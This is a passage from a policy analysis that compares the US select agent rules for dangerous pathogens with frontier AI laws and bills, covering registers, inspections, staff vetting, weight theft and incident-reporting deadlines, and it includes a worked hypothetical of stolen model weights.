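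Anderson-Samways and Acharya make a related criticism, although they favour licensing. They think AI's extreme risks most resemble those of engineered pathogens that do not exist yet, which a list of known dangers mostly misses. They prefer Canada's approach, which keeps a list but also requires laboratories to assess and control the risks of research that could make any pathogen more harmful.

One of their interviewees suggested why the American program has not moved in that direction. After an accident, officials can say the laboratory should have followed the checklist, but they may share the blame if inspectors judged the risk themselves. An AI regulator that approved training runs on its own judgement would face the same pressure and might resort to checking paperwork.

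Other critics object to this kind of comparison altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews papers comparing AI with nuclear technology and answers the complaint that the two are too different. It finds that researchers also use the analogy to learn what would fail for AI and to get ambitious proposals discussed, and that neither use depends on close similarity. The same defence applies to comparisons with pathogens. Texas A&M's failure to report incidents is evidence about the incentives regulated institutions face, even if AI models are unlike pathogens.

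### The features compared

| Feature | What the biology cases showed | Does AI law have it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named accountable official | The regulator knows whom to call, but officials at Texas A&M knew of an infection and did not report it | Partly: New York requires three contacts | Give one person the authority and the legal duty to report |
| Register updated before changes | It ties agents to people and rooms, but one amendment took more than a year | No: New York's register does not cover training runs | Add a notice of each planned run, with no wait for permission |
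| Immediate notice, then a fuller form | Officials hear early, but a form without the right categories hid repeated failures | Partly: the EU code requires updates, California does not | Require a short notice within a day and a later report on causes |
| Duty on the unregistered | Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024 | No | Extend the duty to anyone who holds unreleased weights |
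| Government vetting of staff | It bars very few people, and Ivins presumably passed | No | Pass a law authorising the checks, for a doubtful benefit |
| Inspection | Inspectors counted vials while Dugway shipped live anthrax | Not in the state laws | Let officials read logs and question staff |
| Confidential hotline | It received one report in 2024 | Partly: California has a portal, but protects few employees | Protect all staff and contractors who use it |
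| Yearly public summary | The first took 13 years, and the latest omits causes | Partly: California's first is due in January 2027 | Publish incidents by type and cause |

The register would be one of the easier features to improve. Select agent laboratories averaged about four approved amendments each to their registrations in 2024. The Commerce Department expected to cover 15 AI developers, and if they filed notices at the same rate, officials would receive about 60 a year. Companies change their plans more often than laboratories do, but officials could handle even several times that number if the notices didn't need approval.

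The penalty for failing to register would also have to rise. A large developer that fails to file in New York faces a fine of $1,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education RAISE Act enters into force*. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

An AI register can be more open than the select agent register, which is secret. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the public register in the FRONTIER bill, which would show who is working at frontier scale. Most of the companies are already well known, so publishing their names would disclose little. The locations of their model weights should stay confidential.

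Personnel vetting is the weakest candidate for carrying over to AI. A contractor with a clean record and a grievance would pass an FBI check. The select agent rules also exclude foreign scientists who have only a work permit, and AI companies could lose valuable staff under a similar rule. Mitch and colleagues include wider access to government vetting among their options for voluntary cooperation, and a company could use it for the few people who can copy model weights. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe their own staff screening to the government, which is much less intrusive than government vetting.

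Inspection is more promising, depending on what inspectors check. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules, in which unannounced inspections found more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Two of their interviewees said that laboratories tidy up, and sometimes fudge data, when they know an inspector is coming. Unannounced visits would help an AI inspector check who can access a model's weights. They would help less with testing the model itself, because a developer can train it in advance to do well on a known test. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping such tests secret and changing them often.

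Hiring inspectors may be the hardest part, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Most select agent inspectors have advanced degrees in relevant subjects, although one interviewee complained that some come straight from university and get five days of training. The FRONTIER bill largely avoids the hiring problem by using private auditors. Under the House of Representatives text, each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired would therefore have a reason to be lenient that a government inspector doesn't have.

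A yearly summary will contain little if officials remove everything that could identify a company. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving independent experts at universities and non-profit groups details of incidents, near misses and safety measures, but sharing commercially sensitive facts about development only with governments. Those experts could do some of the work that the Sunshine Project did at Texas A&M, without needing a public records law. New York's office will publish annual reports starting in 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

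### Four differences between models and microbes

Counting vials is a poor way to detect the theft of a bacterium, because a thief can take a few drops and regrow it. Model weights pose a similar problem, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the developer would not find anything missing.

Theft of model weights is in one respect easier to detect than theft of a select agent, because the weights are so large. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly two hours. A company that limits and records what leaves the machines holding its weights has a fair chance of noticing a theft, whereas no alarm detects a few drops of a select agent carried out in a pocket. The AI version of an inventory should therefore be a log of who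 opened the weights and how much data went out.

After a theft, though, the developer is worse off than the laboratory, because finding one stolen copy does not establish that there are no others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that a watermark hidden in the weights may help to identify a stolen copy, but that a thief can weaken or remove it by altering the model. It also notes that a developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access once it openly releases a model's weights. A reporting duty on everyone who holds weights therefore makes sense only for unreleased models. For released models, it would cover anyone who had downloaded the weights.

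A more serious difference is that an AI licence might have to be decided before anyone knows what the model can do. A scientist who orders plague knows what it does, but regulators would have to guess if a training licence depended on a model's future abilities. Anderson-Samways and Acharya accept this, and suggest that a government might have to slow or pause development when it cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable. That would be a much larger intervention than anything in the select agent rules.

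The program's exemption for hospitals, which report a select agent after finding it, is a better precedent for AI than advance registration. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would similarly give developers seven days to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon, even if nobody had misused the model.

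Ortega addresses the same uncertainty by proposing that developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, and the developer would later report any event that weakened a claim in it. The approach doesn't require a list of dangers, but developers could reduce what they have to report by making fewer or vaguer claims. Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that officials could review each case before release.

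The small number of AI developers is partly an advantage, because a regulator could station inspectors at each one. According to Ortega, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Two inspectors at each of 15 AI developers would be 30 people, about half the 62 inspector positions that the select agent program had in 2017. But a regulator with so few companies will struggle to tell whether a year with few reported incidents reflects good practice, luck or concealment. It may also hesitate to suspend a leading developer, its heaviest penalty, because that could cut off millions of customers, a much larger disruption than the interrupted research when one of 230 laboratories is suspended.

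Both the select agent program and the frontier AI laws in New York and California let the regulated party decide whether the rules apply. Dugway's anthrax became exempt from every control when staff declared it dead. A developer that puts its training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties as a frontier developer in either state, and neither state asks to see the calculation. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that the health department suggested considering independent tests of select agent material after the Dugway incident, and they guess that the laboratory would have found an outsider's results harder to ignore than its own.

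It is easier for an outsider to check how much compute a developer used than to check whether anthrax has been inactivated. Testing a sample for live spores can use it up, but an auditor can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time as often as necessary. A reporting requirement for AI could be modeled on the 2017 rule on inactivation. A developer that claims to be just under the compute threshold could be required to keep its calculation for several years, redo it after any further training, and count the compute it spent on generating training data with a larger model.

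### A stolen copy, and no harm

Suppose a security engineer at a large American AI developer finds that a contractor's account has copied a frontier model's weights to an outside server. The developer disables the account but does not know whether the contractor took the weights or someone else stole the password. Nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

This is a theft under the logic of Form 3, because someone took the material without authorisation. It is not a loss, because the developer can still account for its own copy. The developer would have to tell the regulator and the police immediately, without waiting to learn who was responsible, and send a written report within a week with its access logs and the first results of its investigation. The regulator would refer the case to the FBI and ask why a contractor's account had access to the weights. If the company that owned the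 outside server found the copy, it would also have to report, because the duty applies to anyone who has the material.

The AI laws and bills give very different answers.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules, by analogy | Yes | 4 March, then the full form by 10 March |
| California's SB 53 | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None |
| Earlier text of the RAISE Act | Probably | 6 March |
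| EU code of practice, if the developer has signed it | Yes | 8 March |
| FRONTIER bill | Yes | 6 March |
| AI Incident Reporting bill, if it covers the model | Yes | 10 March at the latest |

New York and California both considered wider wording. National Law Review describes a version of New York's law that listed theft, unauthorised access and "escape of model weights" as safety incidents. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the theft of a frontier model probably would. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* reports that late amendments in California added the condition that someone must die or be injured, and legislators could close the gap by deleting those few words.

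Suppose criminals then use the stolen copy in September in an attack that injures someone. The developer would now have to report to both states, but it might not connect the attack with the theft for some time, if ever. By then the thief would have had the model for at least six months. If the developer had reported the theft in March, police could have asked the server's owner to preserve evidence, and officials could have warned other companies that employed the same contractor. Neither step is certain to recover every copy, but both are far more useful in the first few days. A seven-day deadline is therefore too long for reporting a theft, though the AI Incident Reporting bill would let the Commerce Department set a shorter one.

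The developer may still prefer to keep quiet, because a report would reveal that it had given a contractor too much access. Texas A&M had a similar reason, since an honest report would have exposed its other violations. The AI Incident Reporting bill addresses this problem more directly than the other proposals. It would bar the government from using a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, except to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would remain liable for anything investigators could prove from independent sources, and failing to report could cost it up to $2 million a day.

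The bill's protection may go too far, because it also says that no government may use the information "to regulate" the developer. The select agent program tightened its rules on dead samples after a series of failures, many of them reported by the laboratories themselves. An AI company could argue that the bill's wording prevents officials from using its reports to tighten rules in the same way. The bill allows officials to use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but a court might have to decide whether that includes writing a new rule.
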